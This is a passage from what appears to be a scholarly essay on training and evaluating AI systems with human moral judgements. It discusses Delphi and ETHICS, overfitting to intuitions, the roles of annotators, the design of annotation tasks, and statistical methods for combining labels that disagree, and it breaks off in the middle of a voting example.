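Other researchers have tried to predict judgements about situations described in ordinary language. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released ETHICS, an early benchmark with five parts, on justice, deontology, virtue, utilitarianism and common-sense morality. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they tested GPT-3 and models based on BERT, an earlier language model, and found some promise. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, by Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), notes that ETHICS consists of "clear cut" scenarios. This resembles Rawls's plan to start with easy cases, but a high score on them reveals little about how a model would handle disputed ones.

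Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, went further with Delphi, a system that outputs a moral verdict on almost any short description. They trained it on 1.7 million judgements assembled from ETHICS and other datasets. The annotators were mostly educated white Americans. Delphi labelled "killing a bear" wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong.

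The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi was 92.8 per cent accurate on cases set aside from training. Three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 answers was plausible, and the majority verdict was used. Without example answers in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 60.2 per cent and GPT-4 79.5 per cent. But Delphi had trained on judgements from the same collection and the GPT models had not, so the gap partly reflects that training. In a separate analysis, training on a thousandth of the data gave an accuracy of 86.9 per cent, which suggests that many of the test items were easy or very similar.

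Delphi also made mistakes that people rarely make. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors to a public demonstration found that Delphi classified spending $15,000 or $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as acceptable, but labelled spending $15 billion wasteful. Delphi also classified eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

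Delphi bears only a limited resemblance to Rawls's 1951 procedure, although Jiang and colleagues present it as a large-scale version. Its annotators judged one-line descriptions, and Rawls's filter would have excluded such judgements. Delphi also has 11 billion adjustable numbers, whereas Rawls wanted a few principles. Jiang and colleagues built a second version that combines Delphi's predictions with ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It did slightly worse than the original on ordinary test items but better on morally loaded queries that people had written to trick Delphi.

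### Whether a model of judgements can stay descriptive

Jiang and colleagues say they designed Delphi to predict judgements, not to prescribe a "moral truth". They release its training data without endorsing the judgements in it, and they say Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions.

Talat and colleagues think this position is untenable. They argue that a moral judgement says how people ought to act, so a machine that issues moral judgements prescribes conduct whatever its makers intended. They add that Delphi can at best reproduce the opinions people held when they supplied its data. Moral views change through argument and dissent, and averaging existing opinions is no substitute for that process. Talat and colleagues also point out that some of the data are not about morality. Delphi judged drinking soy milk with a soy allergy to be "bad", which is medical advice.

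The claim that any machine issuing verdicts must be prescriptive seems too strong. If Delphi had output "about nine in ten of our annotators would call this wrong", that would have been a forecast, just as a poll can forecast votes without prescribing how to vote. But Delphi output "It's wrong", with nothing to mark it as a forecast.

One of the project's own tests supports Talat and colleagues better than their general argument does. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to produce 8,094 statements for Delphi to judge, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right and counted any disagreement as an error. Delphi's error rate was 1.3 per cent, and 0.2 per cent when the statements said that people *should* have the right. The assumption is a good one, but it is a moral standard. In a purely descriptive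 test, they would have counted an error only where Delphi's output differed from what annotators thought.

### Three claims that accuracy might support

A high score might seem to show that a model predicts people's judgements, captures the principles behind them, or gives the right verdicts.

Testing a model on cases set aside from training gives direct evidence of how well it predicts similar people's judgements about similar cases. Showing that it predicts well more broadly requires tests on other kinds of case, in other populations and at later dates. Later tests matter because Keswani and colleagues found that, after training, predictions tend to get worse over time for the people whose judgements are least stable.

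Accuracy is much weaker evidence that a model has found people's principles. Agrawal and colleagues' neural network and their final readable model were both right 76.8 per cent of the time, although they work differently, so we cannot tell from the score which, if either, resembles the way people decide. Better evidence comes from predicting how changing one feature of a case will affect people's judgements, then testing the prediction. The researchers did this in three experiments with new participants, after publicly registering their predictions. In one, people chose between saving a dog and a human. They saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved other humans in the same position, as the model implied.

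Even this result allows more than one explanation. Agrawal and colleagues think people exclude criminals from protections they give to other humans. They also consider a wish for retribution and beliefs about the consequences of saving a criminal, but argue that the model already accounted for these by giving criminals a lower value. Choosing between the explanations would take further experiments, perhaps ones that ask people about saving criminals who have already served their sentences.

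The same finding shows why a model's accuracy does not make its verdicts morally right. Agrawal and colleagues called the pattern "criminal dehumanization" and added it to their model to predict people's judgements better. If the pattern is a prejudice, the model became more accurate by reproducing it. We would need a separate reason to think that people judge such cases well before treating the model's verdicts as right.

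*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which participants rated the moral reasoning of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, slightly above that of ordinary Americans and of an expert ethicist. These ratings do not show that the model's reasoning is correct, because they are moral judgements too, and the raters may share whatever errors the model learned from people like them.

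### Ten cases, two exceptions

A model can also match judgements too closely, which statisticians call overfitting. A curve with enough bends can pass through every point on a graph, but if some of the points are wrong, it will follow the errors and predict the next point badly. A flexible model needs a lot of data to avoid this. Agrawal and colleagues' neural network predicted worse than the simple models when trained on small samples, and overtook them only as the samples grew.

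The philosopher Nick Beckstead compared moral theorising to curve-fitting in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). He argued that if moral intuitions are often mistaken, philosophers should not expect the true theory to fit all of them. They should judge a theory by how well it handles broad classes of cases and not reject it because of a few counterexamples.

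Suppose a person judges ten cases in which somebody can save several people by sacrificing one. The rule "save the greater number" matches eight of her judgements. It misses the other two because she condemns pushing a man off a footbridge and cutting up a healthy patient for his organs. A second rule makes exceptions for these two acts and matches all ten judgements.

Let *e* be the probability that any one judgement is mistaken, and suppose that mistakes are independent. If the simple rule is true, she made two mistakes and got eight cases right, which has probability *e*²(1 − *e*)⁸. If the rule with exceptions is true, she made no mistakes, which has probability (1 − *e*)¹⁰. Dividing the second by the first gives the strength of the evidence for the exceptions:

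[(1 − *e*) / *e*]²

If people err 10 per cent of the time, the judgements favour the rule with exceptions by 9² to 1, or 81 to 1. If people err 30 per cent of the time, the ratio is only about 5 to 1, and at 50 per cent the judgements favour neither rule.

These figures leave out how plausible each rule was before anyone heard the judgements. There are 45 ways to choose two exceptions from ten cases. Suppose someone initially thought the simple rule was as likely to be true as all 45 rules with two exceptions put together, and thought those 45 were equally likely. They would then consider the simple rule 45 times as likely as any one of the others. Once the judgements are taken into account, the rule with exceptions is 1.8 times as likely as the simple rule if the error rate is 10 per cent. If the error rate is 30 per cent, the simple rule is about 8 times as likely. The two are equally likely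 at an error rate of about 13 per cent. The simple rule's initial advantage would be smaller if a single principle, such as a ban on using a person's body as a means, accounted for both exceptions.

How far to trust the simple rule therefore depends on the assumed error rate, which means different things in descriptive and normative theories. In a descriptive theory of what this person thinks, an error is an answer that departs from her usual view, and the kidney studies found a rate of roughly 6 to 20 per cent. Errors in a normative theory are false judgements, and nobody has measured how common those are. If departures from her usual view are rare and false judgements are common, the same ten answers can support including the exceptions in an account of her views, but support the simple rule as an account of what she ought to do.

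### Errors that come together

The calculation assumes that her mistakes are independent, and in this example they may not be. Singer would say that both exceptions come from the same aversion to violence at close quarters. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that this aversion misleads her about both cases, and that otherwise she judges both correctly. The evidence then favours the exceptions by 9 to 1 (0.9/0.1) instead of 81 to 1, and a higher chance of being misled would weaken it further.

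More data would make the problem worse. Suppose she condemned ten different rescues that all involved violence at close quarters. Under the formula for independent errors, with an error rate of 10 per cent, her verdicts would be evidence of about 3.5 billion to 1 against the simple rule, although all ten might come from the same aversion. Testing the model on cases set aside for that purpose can detect whether it has fitted random errors, which do not recur in new cases, but would not reveal this problem. The same bias affects the verdicts on the new cases, so a model that has learned the bias predicts them better.

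That is a problem for a normative theory, but not for psychologists who want only to predict judgements. As a remedy, Beckstead suggested being especially suspicious of judgements that fit a known pattern of bias. But deciding which influences are biases requires a moral judgement, as Berker objected to Singer.

### Unfamiliar cases

Rules that fit existing judgements equally well can make different predictions about a new kind of case. The rule with two exceptions does not forbid dropping the man from the footbridge through a trapdoor, yet only 37 per cent of the people in Mikhail's data thought this was permissible. A rule against using a person's body as a means fits the ten original judgements equally well, and it also predicts that most people will condemn dropping him.

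Cases drawn from the same source as the training data seldom provide such a test, because they share its topics and phrasing. With language models, it can be hard to know whether a case is new, because published examples may be in their training data. One earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the scenarios were too familiar, so they took 30 of them and changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. They then asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and had four language models rate both.

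On the original scenarios, the models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99. High correlations were easy to achieve there because people had rated 16 of the acts clearly good and 14 clearly bad. Giving every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would also produce a correlation of 0.99. On the altered scenarios, where many acts were neither clearly good nor clearly bad, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

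| Act | People, original | People, altered | GPT-4o-mini, original | GPT-4o-mini, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a lift door before an elderly neighbour (altered: an elderly mosquito) can get in | −2.36 | +1.22 | −3.47 | −3.28 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully (altered: rightfully) convicted prisoners | +2.60 | −1.35 | +3.86 | +3.81 |

The alterations changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The ratings of Centaur, a model trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, changed by 1.25 points, but not always on the same cases as people's. All four models were released in 2025 or earlier, and the much stronger models of 2026 may well handle the altered cases. The experiment still shows that a model can correlate almost perfectly with people's ratings on familiar cases and make gross errors on slightly different ones.

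Models can also fail to predict the judgements of unfamiliar populations. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 openly available models and found that their moral judgements changed with the language of the prompt. They generally matched human judgements best in English, even when those judgements came from Chinese sources. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) compared models with international surveys and found that the models made cultures look more alike and more permissive than they are. Some of the models were old, however, including a version of GPT-2.

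A model can match people's average preferences well and still misrepresent how much they disagree. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models come close to people's overall preferences in the Moral Machine but exaggerate them until they are almost all-or-nothing. If 60 per cent of people would save one group and 40 per cent the other, a model that always picks the more popular group has the highest possible accuracy, but its output doesn't show that anyone disagreed.

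Predictions can also be harder to test when a case is new to everybody. Researchers can score a prediction about elderly mosquitoes because people readily say what they think about them. When a new technology raises a question nobody has considered, people may have no settled view for a model to predict, and their first answers may change within days. People are also most likely to want guidance from a theory in these cases.

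## What annotators should be asked and what their answers count for

If an annotator labels a chatbot's reply harmless but the engineer collecting the labels thinks it is harmful, whether the engineer may change the label depends on why she asked for it. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgements to cases the designers have no time to examine. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority over how the system behaves, because they represent the wider population. Developers seldom say which role they have in mind, although each role requires choosing, instructing and checking annotators differently.

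### Extension, evidence and authority

An annotator who extends the designers' judgement is like a new examiner trying to mark as the head examiner would. If her answer differs from theirs, she has made a mistake, and they can correct it without reconsidering their own answer.

An annotator who supplies evidence can give the designers a reason to change their minds. If several pharmacists say a chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, a designer who ignores them without better evidence is being irrational.

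Authority gives the designers a reason to act whether or not they are persuaded. Coyne thinks that a lone annotator has no such authority, but that a randomly chosen, representative group might, as a kind of "mini-legislature", if the company agrees to let it decide. The group can settle a dispute without claiming to have found the correct answer.

Most of the table below follows Coyne. The entries on overruling evidence and authority spell out what his account implies.

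| Role | Whom to choose | A suitable question | How to check the answers | When designers may overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | Which reply best fits company policy? | Compare them with the designers' own labels | Whenever they disagree |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Given what you know, is this reply true? | See whether annotators agree with one another | When they have better evidence |
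| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Check the sample; disagreement is part of the finding | When they have better evidence of what the community thinks |
| Authority | A random, representative group | Should the system be able to produce this reply? | Check that the selection was fair | Only within limits set beforehand |

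Some of these roles conflict. Coyne calls extension and authority inconsistent, because a company that drops annotators for disagreeing with its designers can't claim that the remaining ones represent the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, since an answer can match both the designers' opinion and an independent standard only if the two coincide. The exception is when a designer wants the system to follow the independent standard. For example, a designer who wants it to respect a community's sense of what is offensive should choose annotators who know that community, even if their views differ from hers. Evidence and authority are easier to combine. According to the philosopher David Estlund, people have reason to comply with a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get at the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

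Coyne finds minor inconsistencies in two well-known papers from 2022. One describes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human rankings. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted it against applicants for annotation work if they agreed with the researchers less than 75 per cent of the time. This treats annotators as an extension of the researchers' own judgement. But the researchers also asked applicants how well they could identify sensitive speech about different groups, which makes more sense if annotators are supposed to know something the researchers do not. They told annotators to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not say by whose standard. One annotator might have applied company policy, another her own opinion and another what she took to be common opinion, and the labels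 would not show which. Coyne suspects that instructions like these partly explain why annotators in this field so often disagree.

The other paper came from Anthropic, whose researchers mostly let annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They chose annotators for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and did not filter them by agreement, so Coyne counts their judgements as evidence. But the researchers also discussed hard cases with the annotators on a Slack channel. Coyne thinks this diluted the annotators' own judgement, though it may have been necessary in practice. Annotators who follow the same message are no longer independent sources of evidence.

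Coyne's more serious worry is about companies that advertise public or expert input while keeping control. If the system then does harm, the annotators seem partly responsible, though most of the responsibility remains with the company.

### Choosing a role means taking a side in metaethics

Coyne mainly advises splitting annotation by type of question. Designers can settle whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and annotators can apply the designers' taste to more cases. People with relevant knowledge can judge whether the chatbot gives the right dose of a medicine. A sample of the community can supply evidence about which words people find offensive, and a representative body can decide whether the chatbot should take a stance on a politically divisive question or decline to answer. Splitting the work takes more computing power. Someone must also decide how much each set of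 answers counts when they conflict, and Coyne admits that this decision raises the question of roles again.

He says the choice of role depends mainly on what kind of standard lies behind the question, which makes it "effectively a metaethical question", a question about what makes moral claims true. This causes no trouble when annotators are asked about the dose of a medicine, but when they are asked whether a doctor may lie to a dying patient, designers can disagree about the standard, and no set of labels can settle which of them is right. A designer who agrees with Ross will treat the answers as evidence of a moral fact and look for thoughtful, experienced people, though she can hardly decide who judges well in ethics without relying on her own moral judgements. A designer who thinks morality consists of a community's standards will poll the community. One who thinks that no independent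 standard settles the matter will use extension or authority, and will regard talk of evidence as a mistake.

Separating the moral question from the question of what the system should do avoids part of this difficulty. Coyne gives the example of whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election. He grants that there is a factual answer, but he would still let a representative body decide whether the chatbot should give it, since that is a matter of democratic legitimacy. Similarly, someone who shares Ross's view could believe that there is a right answer about the doctor's lie and still deny that a company is entitled to press its own answer on millions of users. The separation helps with decisions about conduct, but a company that trains its system to output "the lie was wrong" still needs to know what that label is evidence of.

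Developers still face the choice if they replace annotators with written principles. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, developers write a list of principles and a language model ranks replies by them. Early studies suggested that this AI feedback does about as well as human rankings on benchmarks, or better, and costs much less. On Coyne's reading, choosing the principles is a form of extension. When the language model applies them, its rankings reflect how people used words like "harmful" in its training text. This is evidence of a sort, but it is unclear whether it is evidence about community standards or something else. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group chosen to be representative supplies the principles. People then judge principles instead of individual replies, and the developers still have to say on whose behalf those people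 are judging. Neuman (2026) writes in *Justice After Identity* that a system trained to win the approval of a pool of raters is aligned with that procedure, but not necessarily with justice.

### How the wording changes the labels

Once a company has chosen a role for annotators, it has to get them to play it. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) tested how much instruction this takes. They randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, who all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second received detailed guidelines and judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third, a control group, also judged whether posts met the criteria, but received only a short definition.

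| Group | Average agreement (per cent) | Agreement corrected for chance (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal view | 73.9 | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7 | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5 | 0.15 |

The corrected figures are so much lower because most labels were the same. In the personal-view group, two people labelling at random in the observed proportions would have agreed roughly two-thirds of the time.

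The official-sounding question made little difference by itself. The control group agreed with one another no more than the people who gave their personal views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided them. People with little guidance seem to rely on their own opinions, so a company that wants annotators to apply its judgement has to write that judgement down at length. Facebook's guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, were 300 pages long. A written policy also has the advantage that outsiders can read it and object to it.

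The high agreement in the guidelines group shows that detailed instructions can get people to apply a definition the same way. It doesn't show that the definition was good, because clear guidelines with a bad definition might have produced just as much agreement. The low agreement in the personal-view group is also ambiguous, since people may have held different opinions or made careless mistakes.

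It also matters whether annotators describe a case or judge it. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented a dress code, a school meals policy, a rule about dogs in blocks of flats and a policy for online comments. Each banned three features, such as high sugar content in meals. Some participants saw a picture or a comment and said which features it had, without seeing the rule. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant ticked any of the three. Other participants read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer. Each setting had 2,000 items, and each item received 20 answers of each kind.

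Logically, the two procedures should give the same result, but people found fewer violations when they judged directly. The average gap was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and dogs and less than 8 for clothes and comments. False ticks might explain part of it. If a participant independently ticks each of three absent features 5 per cent of the time, the researchers will record a violation 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³). But participants who judged directly also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, so false ticks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. The gap remained even when the people who described features were told what their descriptions were for. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they pass judgement, because a wrong verdict could harm somebody.

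The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on direct judgements of new items. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and found too many violations. On average, using feature labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, switching a small model from feature labels to direct judgements raised accuracy by 5.5 points, while keeping the feature labels and using a larger model raised it by only 2.1 points.

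Balagopalan and colleagues treat the direct judgements as arguably the correct target, and they are if the aim is to predict what people would decide. If the aim is to find out whether somebody broke the rule, the same results might mean that human judges are too lenient, and the researchers leave open whether it is better to establish the facts before reaching a verdict. The rules were invented and all the participants came from one crowdwork site, so the gap may be larger or smaller for moral verdicts. Still, anyone who wants to predict a verdict would do well to ask for that verdict. By this standard, all of Röttger and colleagues' groups were describing posts, since a person can think a post hateful without thinking that its author deserves a ban.

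### Preference data and considered judgements

The philosopher Matthew Brophy thinks that developers have unintentionally converged on something like Rawls's method. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025), he likens the raw text a language model first trains on to untested moral intuitions. Annotators' rankings and examples picked by developers correspond to considered judgements. The tendencies the model acquires in training correspond to moral principles, while ethical theories, law and science correspond to background theories. Repeated rounds of training, testing and correction correspond to adjusting judgements and principles to fit each other.

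Brophy places the written constitution among the principles in one part of this scheme and among the background theories in another. As a background theory it would need independent support, but he concedes that a company's constitution is a set of instructions, not an independently verified theory. He also concedes that the designers do any genuine reflection, since the model holds no beliefs, and that companies usually want compliant behaviour more than justified moral beliefs.

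The comparison between preference data and considered judgements bears most directly on annotation. Brophy describes preference data as "often unrefined", and checking it against each of Rawls's conditions shows how much refining it still needs.

| Rawls's condition | Ordinary annotation |
|---|---|
| The judge knows the facts and has heard everyone concerned | Annotators read a short text and usually cannot ask questions |
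| The judge weighs reasons on each side and is willing to reconsider | Annotators give one answer and go on to the next item |
| The judge has nothing to gain or fear from the verdict | Annotators have no stake in the case, but may lose work if they disagree with the designers |
| The judge feels certain | Annotators often have to choose even when they are unsure, and the data show only the choice |
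| Competent judges generally agree | Few people label each item, and a majority label hides their disagreement |
| The judge does not consciously apply a principle | Annotators with guidelines do exactly that |
| The case is real, and preferably of an everyday kind | Many cases are invented |

One advantage of ordinary annotation is that a stranger choosing between two kidney patients is more disinterested than either patient's family. But the risk that her answers will be rejected gives her a reason to guess what the designers want. This helps if the aim is to extend the designers' judgements to new cases, but it makes her answers worse evidence about ethics.

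Rawls's ban on consciously applying principles excludes the labels that show the most agreement. In Röttger and colleagues' study, the annotators given guidelines agreed far more than the other groups because they were following a written definition, so Rawls would not have counted their labels as evidence for that definition. A company that writes a constitution, trains annotators to apply it, and then reports that their judgements support it is arguing in a circle.

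### What a choice leaves out

Even a calm, disinterested and confident choice shows little of what somebody thinks. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 Americans about who should get a kidney. Participants imagined being community members of a hospital committee, said which facts about patients should count, and then explained their choices in three comparisons between patients. Two of the comparisons were the same for everyone and came from the cases that Boerstler and colleagues had found unstable. Fourteen of the 20 chose patient A in one and 12 did in the other.

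Half of the participants used cut-off points or other rules that a simple weighted sum cannot represent. Some considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One said that a child's loss of a parent was enormous suffering whether it happened to one child or two, and that she did not know how to weigh one against the other. A model that adds 0.8 points for every child would favour the parent of two, but this participant did not. Others had learned at the start of the interview that people on dialysis live five to ten years on average, and thought a patient's waiting time mattered only once it reached that range.

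People also made the same choice for different reasons. Some favoured the patient who had waited longer because they thought that patient was in more danger, others because of the time already spent suffering on dialysis, and others because it seemed fair to respect the queue. If they then learned that this patient was in less danger, those who cared about urgency should switch to the other patient, and those who cared about the queue should not. Nobody could predict this difference from their earlier choices alone, because those choices were identical.

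Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether a factor mattered. One had said that a patient's working hours should be irrelevant, then used them to judge how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six lacked confidence in their decisions, and some wanted more information about the patients. One chose patient A, which is all an ordinary survey would have recorded, and added, "But I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision".

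Twenty people making three comparisons each are enough to show that such differences exist, but not how common they are. The explanations may also be incomplete, because many people in Hauser and colleagues' study could not justify the pattern of their verdicts. When Keswani and colleagues asked participants which general strategy they had followed, many said they had assigned weights to features but could give only a rough order of importance. Some confused their own strategy with the one they would recommend as a policy. The reasons participants gave while deciding were more informative than their answers to this question.

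Interviews are expensive. Participants received at least $20 each, so at three comparisons per interview, collecting 1.7 million judgements, as many as Delphi was trained on, would cost over $11 million in participant payments alone. The researchers suggest adding short interviews to ordinary surveys, which seems a sensible compromise.

### Redesigning the task

The differences between morality and grammar that remain after the earlier objections suggest several changes to annotation, and people's inconsistency suggests another, though each change has drawbacks.

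**Annotators should be told what to report.** Agreement among annotators does not settle what is right, so an annotator needs to know whether to report a company's policy, her community's opinion, her own moral view or her preference about how the system should behave. These are four separate questions about the doctor's lie. Asking all four means paying for four answers per case or covering a quarter as many cases. Annotators may also confuse the questions, as some of the kidney participants confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. Results from Röttger and colleagues' control group suggest that changing a few words will not always prevent this.

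**Annotators should answer some items twice.** It is hard to tell a real difference of opinion from carelessness with only one round of labels. Asking the same people again gives some indication of how much of the disagreement comes from individuals contradicting themselves. If one question in ten is a repeat, the company gets a tenth fewer new cases for the same money. Annotators may recognise a repeated case and copy their earlier answer, so it helps to space the repeats out and change irrelevant details. Some repeats should use different wording to bring out conflicting intuitions.

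Annotators should state their confidence and explain their answers, because moral exceptions, unlike irregular verbs, need justifying. *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023) had five people judge whether an action was morally appropriate in a pictured situation and explain their answer in their own words. Another worker reviewed each explanation, and the researchers dropped judgements whose explanations made no sense. For example, someone who approved of reading in a given situation because "reading a book is always great" had evidently not considered the situation.

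A reviewer may call an explanation implausible because she disagrees with its moral outlook. A safer rule would be to exclude a judgement only when the explanation shows that the annotator misread the case, and to keep the excluded judgements on file. Explanations also take time to write, and annotators will make some of them up after reaching a verdict. Confidence ratings are quicker to collect, but they may be less stable than the verdicts, so they need repeating too.

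**Annotators should be able to revise their answers.** A person can come to reject a moral rule she has been applying correctly, and a procedure that takes only one answer per case will never record the change. Annotators could see several related cases and relevant principles, then return to their first answers. Brophy also wants revision in the other direction, so that firm verdicts on new cases can force developers to change the constitution. He wrote in 2025 that constitutional AI might lack this step.

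Whoever picks the related cases can steer the result. An annotator considering the footbridge case may become more willing to push the man after reading about the bystander at the switch, and less willing after reading about the surgeon who cuts up a healthy patient. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of two cases influenced even specialists in ethics. One safeguard is to give different material to randomly chosen groups. If groups that began with similar answers end with very different ones, the material probably caused the difference, and it would be misleading to present either group's final answers as what people think on reflection.

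Revised answers are also less useful for testing principles. If an annotator changes her verdict to fit a principle she has just read, the new verdict is not independent evidence for that principle. Developers should therefore keep the first answers for testing principles and use the revised ones as a record of what annotators think after reflection.

A dataset of moral judgements should keep each person's answers, because moral disagreements, unlike differences of dialect, are usually real conflicts, and recording only the majority label hides them. Röttger and colleagues point out that it also risks discarding the beliefs of minorities. Keeping individual answers has drawbacks, though. Many training methods are designed for one label per item, and a collection of people's moral opinions is sensitive information that somebody has to protect. Measuring the spread of opinion on a single item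 can also take dozens or even hundreds of annotators. One study of toxic language that Röttger and colleagues cite recruited 641 people but could ask them about only 15 examples.

If 45 per cent of annotators condemn one act and 45 per cent condemn another, only separate records of each annotator's answers can show whether the same people condemned both.

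## How to combine judgements that disagree

Suppose 100 annotators read about a doctor who lied to a dying patient about how long he had left. Sixty call the lie wrong and 40 call it permissible. A company that has kept all 100 answers still has to decide what to train its system on.

If the question has one correct answer, and each annotator judges independently and is right more often than not, the company should use the majority label, "wrong". If it wants to know what the community thinks, it should report the split of 60 to 40, give or take about 5 points for sampling error. If the annotators are making a decision that everyone will have to live with, the company needs a fair procedure. Coyne distinguishes annotators who supply evidence from those who have authority, and says majority rule is the usual default for authority. Majority rule is easier to defend when the same people vote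 on many issues, because those who lose one vote can win another.

These readings of the 60–40 split lead to very different levels of confidence. Suppose each annotator is right 60 per cent of the time, whichever answer is correct. Twenty more people said "wrong" than "permissible", and each extra answer multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so together they favour "wrong" by 1.5²⁰ to 1, about 3,300 to 1. The company could then be almost certain that the lie was wrong, and it should have expected about 40 mistaken answers. If the company is instead studying the community's opinion, those 40 answers show that the community is deeply divided.

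### Condorcet's jury theorem

The first reading relies on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct. Each of *n* voters, where *n* is odd, gives the correct answer with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than n/2

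where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *n*. If *p* is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 11 is right (per cent) | Majority of 101 is right (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 25 | 2 |
| 0.51 | 53 | 58 |
| 0.60 | 75 | 98 |

The theorem does not show which row applies. For a question about a medicine, a company can test annotators on cases where it knows the answer, but nobody has such a test for the doctor's lie. If most people share a prejudice about a moral question, *p* for that question is below one half, and hiring more annotators would make the majority label more likely to be wrong.

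Shared upbringing or training also undermines the independence that the jury theorem requires, even if people judge well on average. Suppose a society's moral education is good on three-quarters of questions, where each member is right 70 per cent of the time, and bad on the rest, where each is right only 30 per cent of the time. Average accuracy is still 60 per cent. But a majority of 11 is right about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if their errors were independent, and a majority of 101 is right 75 per cent of the time instead of 98. Adding more voters would not raise accuracy above 75 per cent, because large majorities are almost always wrong about the questions on which everyone learned the same mistake.

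One remedy is to recruit annotators whose mistakes are likely to differ. Coyne argues that when annotators supply evidence about something like harm, a wide range of backgrounds matters more than matching the population's proportions, because people often notice only the harms that someone in their own position would suffer. Another remedy is to give less weight to people who influence one another. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues raise this possibility in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), and note that unequal weights break the democratic norm of anonymity, under which it makes no difference who cast which vote. Breaking that norm matters little if the annotators are witnesses to a fact, but it is a serious problem if they are supposed to represent the public.

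### Estimating each annotator's errors

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how often each annotator errs without knowing any of the correct answers. It was meant for cases such as several doctors assessing the same patients. It works in a loop:

1. Take the majority's answer to each item as a first guess at the correct one.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with the guesses to estimate how often she condemns permissible acts and how often she permits wrong ones.
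3. Use these error rates to calculate how probable each answer is, with more weight on annotators who seem to make fewer mistakes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until they stop changing.

Weighting annotators by their accuracy can overturn a majority. An annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time multiplies the odds that her answer is correct by 9. Five who are each right 60 per cent of the time multiply the odds for their answer by about 7.6 together, so one careful annotator outweighs five careless ones who disagree with her. This is useful when people label photographs and some of them click at random.

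In ethics the same procedure can make a moral minority look like poor annotators. Suppose ten people judge 100 acts and agree about 80 of them. The other 20 all involve helping somebody to die, which six people condemn and four permit. The first guesses match the majority view, so each of the four appears to have made 20 mistakes and each of the six none. The next round therefore gives the four less weight, and the procedure turns a 6–4 split into near-certainty that helping somebody to die is wrong. If the company then drops annotators with high error rates, the next set of judgements will contain no dissent about these acts.

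Four careless annotators who each mislabelled 20 acts could get error rates similar to the minority's, but their errors would be scattered, whereas the minority's "mistakes" all fall on the same 20 acts. The method assumes that annotators err independently, so it doesn't use this pattern. An engineer can look for it separately, and repeated items will help her tell dissent from carelessness.

### A voting rule inside preference learning

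Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when hidden context varies, scores fitted to people's choices, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, rank the options by a voting rule called the Borda count. Hidden context is anything that affects an annotator's answer but that the model does not receive, such as who she is or which instructions she followed. An option's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to each of the other options.

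This can go against the majority. Suppose the 100 annotators compare three replies to a question about the doctor's lie. Reply A condemns the lie, reply B says it depends on what the patient wanted to know, and reply C excuses it. Sixty people rank the replies A, B, C, thirty rank them B, C, A, and ten rank them C, B, A. These proportions come from an example in Siththaranjan and colleagues' appendix.

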